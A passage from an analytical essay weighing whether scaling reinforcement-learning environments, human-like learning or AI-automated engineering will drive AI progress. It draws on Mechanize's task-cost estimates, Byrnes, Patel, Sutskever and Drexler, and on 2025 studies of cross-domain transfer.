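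Supporters can answer that companies have increased computing power without improving the training environments, and that good environments will bring a jump in performance. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* is a sceptical reply, and the scepticism in its title is fair, since people can repeat this argument after every disappointing round. To test the argument, supporters would have to say in advance how good and how varied the environments must be.

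### Who makes the tasks

The text that trained GPT-2 already existed and cost almost nothing to copy. RL tasks need graders, and *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes the resulting shortage of tasks. Most collections of tasks for AI agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten items, enough to test a model but far too few to train one, and people can't write thousands more for every field.

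Replication training was meant to solve this problem, but Mechanize soon began to stress quality instead. Two months after the first essay, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that AI companies would move away from automatically generated tasks and spend thousands of dollars on each one. The company's figure of $2,400 of computing power per task comes from this essay. The figure assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times, writing 500,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of $480 at $15 per million tokens, and that developers use the task five times. The founders admitted that, for a fixed budget, better tasks mean fewer of them. By May 2026, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026), in *Introducing GBA Eval*, called the company's approach "quality-first, quantity-second".

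According to a recruitment page from Mechanize, one engineer typically takes about a week to make a task. If each task represented a week of human work, engineers would need 25,000 working years to build enough tasks to supply the 25,000 working years of practice. If each represented a year of work, 500 engineers could finish in about a year. Long tasks therefore make the plan look much more feasible. Using AI systems to build tasks would too, and the company already does this for part of the work.

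*Echoverse* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft Research, notes that automated methods can now produce hundreds of environments and thousands of checkable tasks at a time. But in its announcement of the project, Microsoft Research favours "fidelity over sheer count" and aims its environments at abilities that models lack. That approach is closer to engineering particular skills than to the broad training in Amodei's comparison with web text.

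Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from both the argument for more of them and the argument for more expensive ones. Its investors include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas.

The company's public test resembles the replication tasks its founders proposed. Models get 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, and can watch a reference emulator run. The grader replays recorded button presses in both emulators and compares every frame. Yang said the models' emulators usually start a game correctly and then go wrong during play. Most models tested only the start-up. Stronger ones, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes pressed buttons to get past the start menu, but none played the games.

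METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and doesn't sell training environments, saw something similar when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote text versions of the card games Slay the Spire and Balatro. The games were mostly playable, but their faults tended to appear only after longer play or to an experienced player. Replication training was supposed to correct this tendency to stop when the work looks finished. The results show that the training these models had received by spring 2026 hadn't corrected it, but they don't show that broader training would fail. Erdil still thinks models generalise poorly from RL, but he also still thinks variety produces generalisation.

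### Tasks that nobody can check

Amodei is very confident about work with checkable results, such as programming. He told Patel that his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" is about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that people become good at both kinds of work, so if models really generalised, it shouldn't matter so much which kind a program can grade. Amodei answered that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which is why he is "almost sure" about the latter. If he is wrong, he expects models to do all the checkable work and only part of the rest.

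His comparison with GPT-2 is weakest for skills that are hard to grade. GPT-2 learned from web text, which people wrote for their own reasons and which discusses good judgement and the quality of novels as readily as arithmetic. A collection of environments contains only tasks that somebody has found a way to grade. Adding more of them could teach a model to check every formula in a financial spreadsheet and still give it little practice at deciding whether the growth assumption is sensible. Marking schemes written by specialists help with some of these judgements. But a scheme can reward good judgement only as far as its author can describe it in advance, and a marker may approve a forecast today that isn't proved wrong for five years.

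## The view that today's systems lack a human way of learning

People become good forecasters, managers and novelists without anyone building a grader for them. Some researchers conclude from this that people have a way of learning that current AI systems lack. If they are right, making training loops cheaper or more varied won't give these systems that way of learning.

This view has two versions. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher, thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never learn as people do. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, thinks developers can achieve human-like learning by building on present systems, but that something large is still missing. If language models come to learn new jobs the way a new employee does, Byrnes will have been wrong, but Patel could still be right.

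### One brain design

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random, and he thinks it accounts for most of human intelligence.

For readers who doubt this, Byrnes makes a similar argument about the whole brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with that same design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that a fairly compact learning algorithm can do all of this. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and says nobody has discovered it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting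 theories of what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

This is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but not that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes states the second claim as his belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay. He accepts that he could be wrong and expects the answer to become clear quite soon.

One objection is that somebody would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed, given how much money it would make. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies. But people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and many mathematical proofs look simple only after someone has spent years finding them. These examples show that people could have missed the algorithm, but not that they probably have.

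Byrnes uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to work out things one doesn't already know, as in his example of a person who learns to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. He also imagines a future AI system whose training happened to include nothing about cryptocurrency. The system might have no answer when first asked about it, but after a day of reading and experimenting with the code, it would know more than the world's experts. By this standard, a model that builds good workbooks after training on thousands of them has shown very little general intelligence.

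### Learning linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but he says a language model trained on no grammatical text would not.

Byrnes proposes an experiment in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay from March 2026. A developer would train a language model on data without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's input and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

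His reason is that, for each token it writes, a model passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. To understand eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning), the model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. If it has to work out every concept from scratch, it runs out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors. It starts the next token with the same weights, so it understands the textbook no better than before. Writing notes doesn't help, in Byrnes's view, because the model has to read its notes in the same way. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, so a sentence she couldn't follow in the first week is clear a month later.

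A critic in the same discussion replied that models can get around the limit by writing notes. When a model writes down a conclusion from its last layers, its first layers can use it on the next pass. With a good enough explanation of matrices, the early layers might process the idea quickly and leave the later ones free for eigenvectors. RL could train models to write explanations that work well for them. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered matrices.

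They agree that current models would fail, but disagree about whether larger models with more RL could succeed. That depends on how much of a new concept a model can compress into a few lines that it can then read quickly, and neither of them measured this. Byrnes says nobody has run the full experiment. It would be expensive, because it would require filtering an enormous body of text and pre-training a capable model on the rest.

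### Two programming students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started Safe Superintelligence, makes the more limited claim that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said this in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said models resemble the first student but practise even more, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations. So a model can win contests and still be poor at everyday programming. Sutskever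 described asking a model to fix a bug. It introduced a second bug, and when he complained about that one, it brought back the first.

He suspects that developers also make this worse by accident. They want good test results when they release a model, so they take ideas for RL environments from the tests. If the resulting skills don't generalize far, test scores will rise faster than the models' usefulness. He offered this as a possible explanation and gave no data for it.

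Sutskever partly accepts the argument, which Amodei makes, that evolution gave people a head start. He thinks it holds for sight and movement, since a five-year-old has seen little of the world but can recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them reliably from little practice. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them. His company had raised $3 billion for this kind of research.

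Like Byrnes, he thinks a capable mind doesn't need to know much at first. He said a human being isn't an AGI by the usual definition, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who could be sent off to become a doctor or a programmer.

Patel has tried to put a number on the difference. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or between 50,000 and more than a million times as many. He considers three objections:

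- **Evolution did the training.** The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and goals of the learning process than to its results.
- **People also learn from their senses.** Counting sight and sound would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are born deaf or blind are just as intelligent, so most of this data can't be essential.
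- **Bigger models need less data.** This is true, but Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less.

The last figure comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which gives a model's prediction error as E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is error that no model can remove. When a developer divides computing power optimally between size and data, the N term is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times as large as the D term. In an infinitely large model the N term disappears, so the model could reach the same total error with a D term 1.82 times as large, which requires 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data.

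Patel's most useful point is that models still learn slowly after pre-training, which should have given them the head start that evolution gives humans. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, but a pre-trained model still needs hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill.

All these comparisons are about learning that changes the weights. Models learn much faster from material in their input. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel acknowledges the optimists' argument that what matters is how efficiently models learn from their input, since a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions.

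### The biologist's slides

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to take a long time to match people. When asked what would be hard for AI, she described part of her recent work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that "we could easily train for that."

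Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Someone could train a model to recognise macrophages on slides prepared this laboratory's way, but the laboratory has many other small tasks of its own, and no one would recover the cost of a training project for each. Employers value people, he argues, because nobody has to build "schleppy training loops for every small part of their job". A colleague can show a new biologist a few cells, explain what to look for, and correct her when she gets one wrong.

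In the same essay, from December 2025, he turns this into a dilemma for people who expect AGI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about RL:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
2. If they will, there is no point in building skills such as Excel into them beforehand.
3. If they won't, AGI isn't close, because jobs are full of tasks that people can learn only by doing them.
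4. So either this training is pointless or AGI isn't close.

Patel thinks the companies' behaviour points to the second possibility. They wouldn't need to teach a model to make a consultant's slides if they expected to automate AI research soon and let the automated researchers solve everything else.

### Is pre-building really pointless?

The argument is logically valid, but its second premise is doubtful, because even an excellent learner might be cheaper to train in advance. Suppose each copy of a model needed $5 of computing power to learn a spreadsheet program. Teaching a million copies separately would cost $5 million, more than the $2 million training project in the earlier example. Patel accepts this point for browsers and terminals, but replies that much of the work in most jobs is specific to one workplace, like the biologist's slides.

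A stronger reply for him would be that a company with an excellent learner could let one copy learn Excel for $5 and then duplicate that copy. The company would still want the skill built in, but it wouldn't need a simulated Excel and 500 graded tasks to teach it. So the fact that companies teach Excel in advance is weak evidence about how well models learn, and the amount of practice involved is much better evidence.

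Companies also need revenue now. A spreadsheet training project that pays for itself in three months is worth doing even if a better learner will make it obsolete in a year. Patel is right that automating AI research doesn't require slide-making, but a company could use revenue from slide-making to fund that research.

The most serious objection is that training in RL environments might itself produce a general learner. Amodei and the founders of Mechanize expect varied practice to do this, and a reader of Patel's essay made the same reply to him. If they are right, training a model to make slides also helps it become a general learner, and the dilemma fails.

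Patel has since moved some way towards this position. In his later essay he says RL has produced agents that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from setbacks, which makes them competent enough to start gaining experience in real work. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that learning on the job would make the environments pointless, because the environments would have helped to make such learning possible.

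Patel still calls it an open question how far such training generalises. As a reason for doubt, he cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, why would office exercises prepare a model to build a business? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was explaining a technical problem with input length.

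The first premise also presents too stark a choice. Patel himself expects learning on the job to improve in stages, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. A model that could partly learn on the job might pick up a laboratory's habits slowly and still benefit from knowing Excel on its first day. Others expect faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei as saying that the problem may be easier than it seems, and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel's mid-2026 essay still treats such learning as the next breakthrough.

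AI companies have other good reasons to build environments, so the dilemma doesn't show that they secretly expect slow progress. But they still face the macrophage problem. They need models that can learn thousands of small, local tasks from a few corrections, whether that ability comes from broad training or from something new.

### Progress without a new algorithm

Anyone who thinks current models lack a human way of learning has to explain why these models keep getting better at tasks they haven't seen before. Developers have changed the data and the amount of RL far more than the basic way models learn. Yet models can now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and that person would have to learn how unfamiliar code works along the way. One commenter on Byrnes's essay worried that his argument, if made ten years earlier, would have ruled this out.

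Byrnes replied that these tasks don't require models to learn anything. Large training collections contain at least two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years to read without stopping. Someone who had read it all, he said, could do the eight-hour tasks by recombining what she already knew. In the same way, anyone can picture a fuzzy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits without having seen it or needing a new concept.

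That is plausible for programming. But one can describe almost any success this way afterward, since every solution has some familiar parts. The linear algebra experiment would avoid this problem because the developer would decide in advance which concepts would be new to the model. Until someone runs it, Byrnes relies on less formal evidence. He says that models struggle with unusual private codebases whose many parts depend on each other, and that mathematicians hadn't yet seen models produce useful new conceptual frameworks. Both observations date from March 2026, so they may not hold for newer models.

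Patel and Sutskever have less to explain, because they claim only that models learn inefficiently. Enormous amounts of data can make up for that, and Patel thinks better and broader data has driven most recent progress. He would expect models to improve fastest at work that many people do, which developers can afford to cover, and slowest at work like the biologist's. If models with no special preparation began to learn such local tasks from a few examples and corrections, there would be much less need for a new way of learning.

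Byrnes's critic also suggested that a model that could never have mastered linear algebra from a textbook might still be able to automate AI research. The field already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, and the critic thinks many improvements would need very little new understanding.

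## The view that AI systems will do the engineering themselves

If AI systems can do AI research, they can also build the practice tasks and graders that today's models depend on. Each skill might then still need its own training project, but that project would not need human engineers. A model that learns slowly could be part of a larger system that acquires new skills quickly. Eric Drexler described such a system a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2.

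### General ability without a general learner

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that learns everything and rewrites itself. He started from the way AI skills actually arise. Researchers define a task, choose a design, gather data, train a system and test it, and no single step requires a system that can do everything. He then argued:

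1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research and development.

The first step is an assumption, as Drexler acknowledged, and it includes much of what people dispute. But if it holds, the automated process could supply a system for any task on request. Suppose a bank wants a model that values mergers. One AI service would interpret the request and ask the bank questions, others would design, train and test the model, and another would monitor it in use and collect feedback for the next version. Drexler called the whole collection "comprehensive AI services", and it includes the service of developing new services. He regarded general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities,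 so the collection would have it even if the merger model could only value mergers.

Like Chollet, Drexler separated learning from skill. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems, and a released model can work without learning anything more. Drexler's proposal amounts to Chollet's idea of counting the developer as part of the system, except that the developer is automated.

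Copies of such a system could also pool their experience. If N copies work at once and send their results to one training centre, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each copy bears 1/N of the training cost. A thousand copies running shops would gather ten years' experience in under four days. If developers promptly fixed each new kind of error, any given copy would have at most a 1/N chance of being the one that made it.

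The formula counts hours, though, and four days in a thousand shops can't show whether customers will come back next year. It also assumes that the copies do similar work, as Drexler specified. N might be 1 for the biologist's slides, because only one laboratory prepares them that way. Patel expects diminishing returns even in common jobs. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot at work, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

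In 2019, researchers already had programs that searched for better neural network designs and training rules, but people had to define what the programs could search through. Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and "the definition and construction of tasks", to depend on human insight for some time. Defining and constructing tasks is much of what environment companies now do. He thought automating the surrounding routine work could still speed up research a great deal.

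### Ngo's and Shah's objections

Richard Ngo responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a year before he distinguished the task-based and generalisation-based approaches. He agreed that AI services could probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. For example, a model trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding the law as they do. But he doubted that a collection of services could compete with a unified system once developers could build one.

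Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he wrote his comments. He couldn't see how to split this work among separate services for understanding ideas, writing essays and supplying knowledge of AI safety. A system that combined services to do unfamiliar tasks would itself need a broad understanding of the world.

People also use mostly the same mental abilities for everything they do. Ngo argued that if many services needed the same abilities, putting them in one system would be more efficient. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. He thought this kind of rapid learning didn't fit naturally into Drexler's model.

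The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) raised a similar objection in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, basing it on the history of deep learning. In vision and language, systems trained end to end, meaning all at once from raw input to final result, had outperformed those that engineers assembled from separately designed parts. Shah expected collections of services to come first because they need less computing power, but he thought integrated systems would gradually replace them as computing power, data and model size grew.

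In emails that Shah published, Drexler answered that single agents only look simpler because people ignore their inner workings. A system that drives a car and holds a conversation has to learn both skills, and in his report he doubted that training one system end to end was the best way to teach them. He gave the example of a child who runs after a ball. This seldom happens on the road, so a system trained only on driving may not anticipate it, whereas a separate model of human behaviour could learn it from playgrounds. But the example supports broad training just as well, because a single model trained on both roads and playgrounds could also learn it.

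In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, raised a different problem. He asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past examples to train on, and the next technology may not resemble them. A general reasoner might manage it, but could then also replace many of the narrower services. Shah replied that he couldn't really say how to build such a service. He understood Drexler to be projecting from AI's past progress on more and more complex tasks, without giving a detailed account of each task.

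Dai asked whether anyone could train for some skills at all. This is a more serious problem for the view that AI will do its own engineering than Ngo and Shah's objections are, because automating the engineers doesn't help if there is nothing to train on. Ngo and Shah mostly disagreed with Drexler about whether the skills would end up in one system or many.

### Drexler's view after language models

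In 2023, Drexler looked back at his report and thought its abstract model fitted the present quite well, even though language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was providing many services. Developers still adapted it to particular tasks with further training and instructions, and he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services.

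He also pointed out that language models were already helping to train other language models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for example, a model does some of the judging that people would otherwise do. But he noted that basic research had not yet become a self-sustaining automated process.

Ngo and Shah predicted the form of the technology better, since one model now does work that Drexler had expected from many. Drexler's account of how AI is developed has held up better than theirs, because today's models still get most of their skills from a separate training process before release. AI systems could take over that process whether it produces one model or many.

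### The company as the learner

A commenter on Beren Millidge's essay on data made a more recent version of this argument. The commenter granted Millidge's point that current models learn much less efficiently than people, but thought the models might still transform the economy. Companies might automate most jobs within a decade or so by running training loops for one missing skill after another, then do the same for new jobs as they appear.

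AI systems are also taking over parts of this process, starting with the programming. A company's AI agents might eventually notice a missing skill, build a training environment for it and train the next model themselves. The commenter suggested treating the whole automated company as one learner, which might learn faster than a person while using far more data. As evidence, the commenter cited mathematics, where models had made progress within two years that takes human mathematicians several times as long.

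Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to learn a job, and a model needs 1,000 times as much practice. That is 2 million hours, but 10,000 copies practising at once would finish in 200 hours, or just over eight days. The company could then use the trained model everywhere. If the training environment took a year to build, the company would lose this speed advantage, so automating that construction matters as much as running many copies.

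The commenter thought broader training might help too. Claude had improved at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. If models generalised more as they trained on more tasks, each new skill would take less work, until they could learn from a few examples as people do. That would be Amodei's outcome, reached through a lot of engineering. The commenter didn't claim to know whether this view or Millidge's was right. They wanted estimates of what it would cost to give every major job the same treatment as mathematics and coding, and how far that cost would fall.

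Another reader objected that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. This reader's median forecast was that by 2030, AI systems would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person one to three years, and 80% of the time at tasks that take one to three months. The reader thought even that wouldn't be enough to replace managers. The objection also applies inside the automated company. Writing an environment may be a task, but deciding which skills are worth training and noticing that a model has learned the wrong lesson are closer to management.

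Mistakes could also carry over from one model to the next. The first commenter wondered, without much confidence, whether training on faulty practice websites had led agents to blame a bug when a click failed, even when the error was their own. If similar models built the environments, trained in them and checked the results, they might all miss the same fault. Actual use could reveal it, but the company would have to wait for that evidence.

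*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* accepts that models building their own environments could accelerate progress, but sees no reason to expect a sudden threshold. AI systems will help people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones mostly by themselves. A good new kind of environment takes human engineers perhaps a few days, so building one mostly unaided might require a system to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. In 2025, the essay tentatively estimated that this was about three years away.

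### How to learn to run a restaurant

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes rejected this approach as not radical enough, because he expects future AI to need no separate engineering for each skill. One commenter replied that people who expect language models to become AGI would broadly agree with him and wouldn't see an important difference, because either way some process produces an AI system that can do the job. The commenter thought it made little difference whether the system updated itself as it worked or trained on environments that other AI systems had built, as long as the process was quick and cheap. The commenter added that people also have to work out how to learn a skill, and sometimes they go to school.

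Byrnes answered that the two processes are very different in practice, using the example of running a restaurant. He expected believers in language models to propose training a model on a giant set of emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, and perhaps building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human restaurant owners don't learn the business that way. A person can open a restaurant, find out that Tuesdays are quiet or that a supplier delivers late, and adjust.

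He agreed that the difference would matter little for the speed of AI progress if the engineering were always quick, cheap and possible, at least compared with how fast an AI could learn the way humans do. But he thought the engineering often isn't. The files may belong to thousands of separate businesses, or the useful information may never have been written down.

The commenter accepted that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on the overall speed of progress. By the time AI systems could fully automate AI research, the commenter expected them to use some of both methods. The commenter thought an AGI would probably not need the simulation for a case as easy as a restaurant, though it might perform better with one. People would also benefit from building their own training material for hard tasks, especially if one person could learn a skill and pass it on to millions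 of copies. The commenter thought people do too little of this.

They also disagreed about sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Byrnes thought the term often misleads, because people do things nobody has done before, with no examples to learn from. The commenter replied that one can still give an AI system and a person the same material and compare how much each learns.

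By the end, Byrnes and the commenter agreed on more than their opening statements suggested. The commenter expected AI systems to match people at everything eventually, perhaps some time after AGI, without special engineering where people need none. This is close to Byrnes's prediction, except that the commenter expected such systems to keep using dedicated training wherever it improved the results enough to justify it.

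They still disagreed about the period before that, when systems may depend on engineering for skills they can't pick up on their own. The restaurant is harder to simulate than it looks, because the simulation has to include customers who react to a higher price or a new menu, and its builder must already know roughly how they would react. Records from many restaurants could show how customers react on average, but a restaurant on a particular street may differ from the average in ways that decide whether it survives. AI engineers could write the simulation much faster than human engineers without knowing any more about the customers on that street.

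Drexler's pooled experience offers another route, in which AI systems run a thousand real restaurants and share what they learn. Someone would have to trust them with the restaurants before they were good at running them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra restates her co-author Narayanan's argument that testing AI in the world slows progress because developers have to wait for the data and because people may not want to be guinea pigs. Both delays apply to restaurants. A human-like learner would face them too, but it might need only one restaurant.

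### Can a poor learner invent a better one?

For skills that training loops can't teach, supporters of automated engineering suggest that AI systems could first learn to do AI research, for which developers can build training loops, and then discover a better way of learning. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could invent human-like learning, something human researchers have failed to do.

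However, an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it invents. Evolution can't learn as a child does, but it produced children by trial and error over an enormous time. Ngo made a related comparison in 2019, when he considered the possibility that AI progress comes largely from semi-random search with lots of computing power. Automated researchers could run such a search with far better guesses than evolution had. The example of evolution refutes the idea that a poor learner can never produce a better one, but it doesn't show how long automated researchers would take to do so.

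The reader of Millidge's essay who described the automated company gave a more modest reply to the same worry. On this view, current AI only has to help people find the new method sooner, by speeding up ordinary research so that a discovery decades away comes within a few years. People would still supply what the AI can't. Drexler had expected the same division of work, with programs helping people carry out and test their own ideas.

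How much this would help depends on which parts of the work AI speeds up. Suppose a new learning method would take human researchers 30 years. If AI systems did 80% of the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their usual pace, it would take 2.4 + 6 = 8.4 years. If AI systems did only 40% of the work, it would take 1.2 + 18 = 19.2 years. Patel's objection is strongest if most of the time goes into finding the right idea, because that is where he thinks poor learners will fail. It is much weaker if researchers already have plausible ideas and spend most of their time testing them.

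A commenter on Byrnes's essay expected testing to matter because researchers could soon afford to try many new learning algorithms at the scale of the human brain. In 2025, a training run with about as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost perhaps $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Another reader was more sceptical because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its basic learning algorithm, if it has one. Even the first commenter thought that cheaper computing and larger research budgets, leaving aside progress in language models, justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

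## How far training on some tasks improves others

If training on some tasks improves performance on many others, a company needs fewer training loops, whether people or AI systems build them. Researchers can measure this improvement, called transfer, fairly directly by testing a model on several kinds of task, training it with RL on one kind, and retesting it on all of them.

Since mid-2025, several groups have trained models that anyone can download on a narrow range of tasks, then tested them on others. The training usually made the models better at similar tasks. It helped much less with very different tasks, and often made the models worse at them. A few experiments have varied the number of training environments, which is closer to what Amodei and the founders of Mechanize have in mind, and these experiments had more encouraging results.

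### Practice in mathematics alone

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on nothing but mathematics. They used more than 50,000 problems and seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Within mathematics, the models improved so regularly that the researchers could describe the improvement with a formula:

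log L = −k log D + E

L is the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, D is the amount of practice it has had, and E is a constant for each model. The learning efficiency k grows with the model's size N but levels off, following k = K/(1 + N₀/N). With one set of fitted values, K = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion parameters, ten times as much practice cuts the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 11% and those of a 72-billion-parameter model by nearly a quarter.

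This is the kind of published scaling law that Patel said RL lacked, but it covers only mathematics. The models also improved on other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, an American competition. Their scores hardly changed on a programming test and a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at Zebra Puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house and what job each person has.

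Tan and colleagues also found that repeating a small set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones. This seems to contradict Erdil's view that models need great variety, but the researchers tested the models on held-out problems of the same kind. Variety may matter much more for tasks unlike the training problems.

### Which subjects help which

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 openly available models with their pre-RL versions. Their 16 tests covered mathematics, code, and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

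Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. In other subjects, three models lost more than 23 points each, one gained 24, and the average change for the remaining 14 was close to zero. Some of the low scores may also reflect badly formatted answers more than poor reasoning. One model scored 3.26% on a medical test before RL and 1.28% after training on finance, although each question has only three possible answers and guessing should score about 33%.

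Since the 18 models differed in many ways besides their subjects, Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one field. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 in the other two fields combined. It got better at code but worse at questions about law, medicine and finance. The copy trained on code also got worse at those questions. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-based questions did too, although its mathematics improved.

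Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on whether two tasks need similar reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by strict logical steps, whereas a legal question and a medical one may have little in common. They say transfer stayed weak whichever model they started from, but one of their runs is an exception. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics gained 6.47 points on mathematics and a statistically significant 1.41 points on other tasks.

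In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). They trained the models on 3,000 examples from one field at a time, and then on all 18,000 together.

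The models improved at mathematics, code and science when they trained on other fields, but they improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when they trained on those fields directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because pre-training had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice helped the models use it. This fits the results, but the researchers didn't vary the pre-training to check. Even in mathematics, code and science, training on other fields raised scores much less on the hardest tests.

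The model trained on the whole mixture did about as well in each field as a specialist model trained only on that field, and sometimes better. But the mixture included the same 3,000 examples from that field that the specialist was trained on, plus 15,000 others. So the result shows that combining the six fields did little harm to performance in any of them, but not that a broad mixture can replace training in a field.

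Cheng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their full collection of 92,000 examples and compared it with three others whose RL had concentrated on mathematics and science. Their model scored 39.4% on Zebra Puzzles, which only it had practised, while the others scored about 1% or less. On two tests outside the six fields, it scored slightly below the best of the other three.

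The table questions are the closest to the spreadsheet example. The model practised on two sets of table questions and scored 74.2% and 44.9% on tests from those sets, while the best of the other models scored 54.4% and 38.1%. On FinQA, a test about figures in financial reports that the model hadn't practised, it scored 34.7% and the others scored between 34.3% and 37.6%. Practising two kinds of table question apparently gave the model no advantage on a third, but the models differ in more than their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

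Hu and colleagues found that mathematics practice improved programming, as did Cheng and colleagues, but Tan and colleagues found almost no effect. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary mathematics problems with harder ones, the AIME mathematics score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Tan and colleagues used mathematics problems from the same collection, after it had been filtered for difficulty, and also tested programming with HumanEval. The best practice for one subject may therefore be worse for others.

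### New skills or better odds

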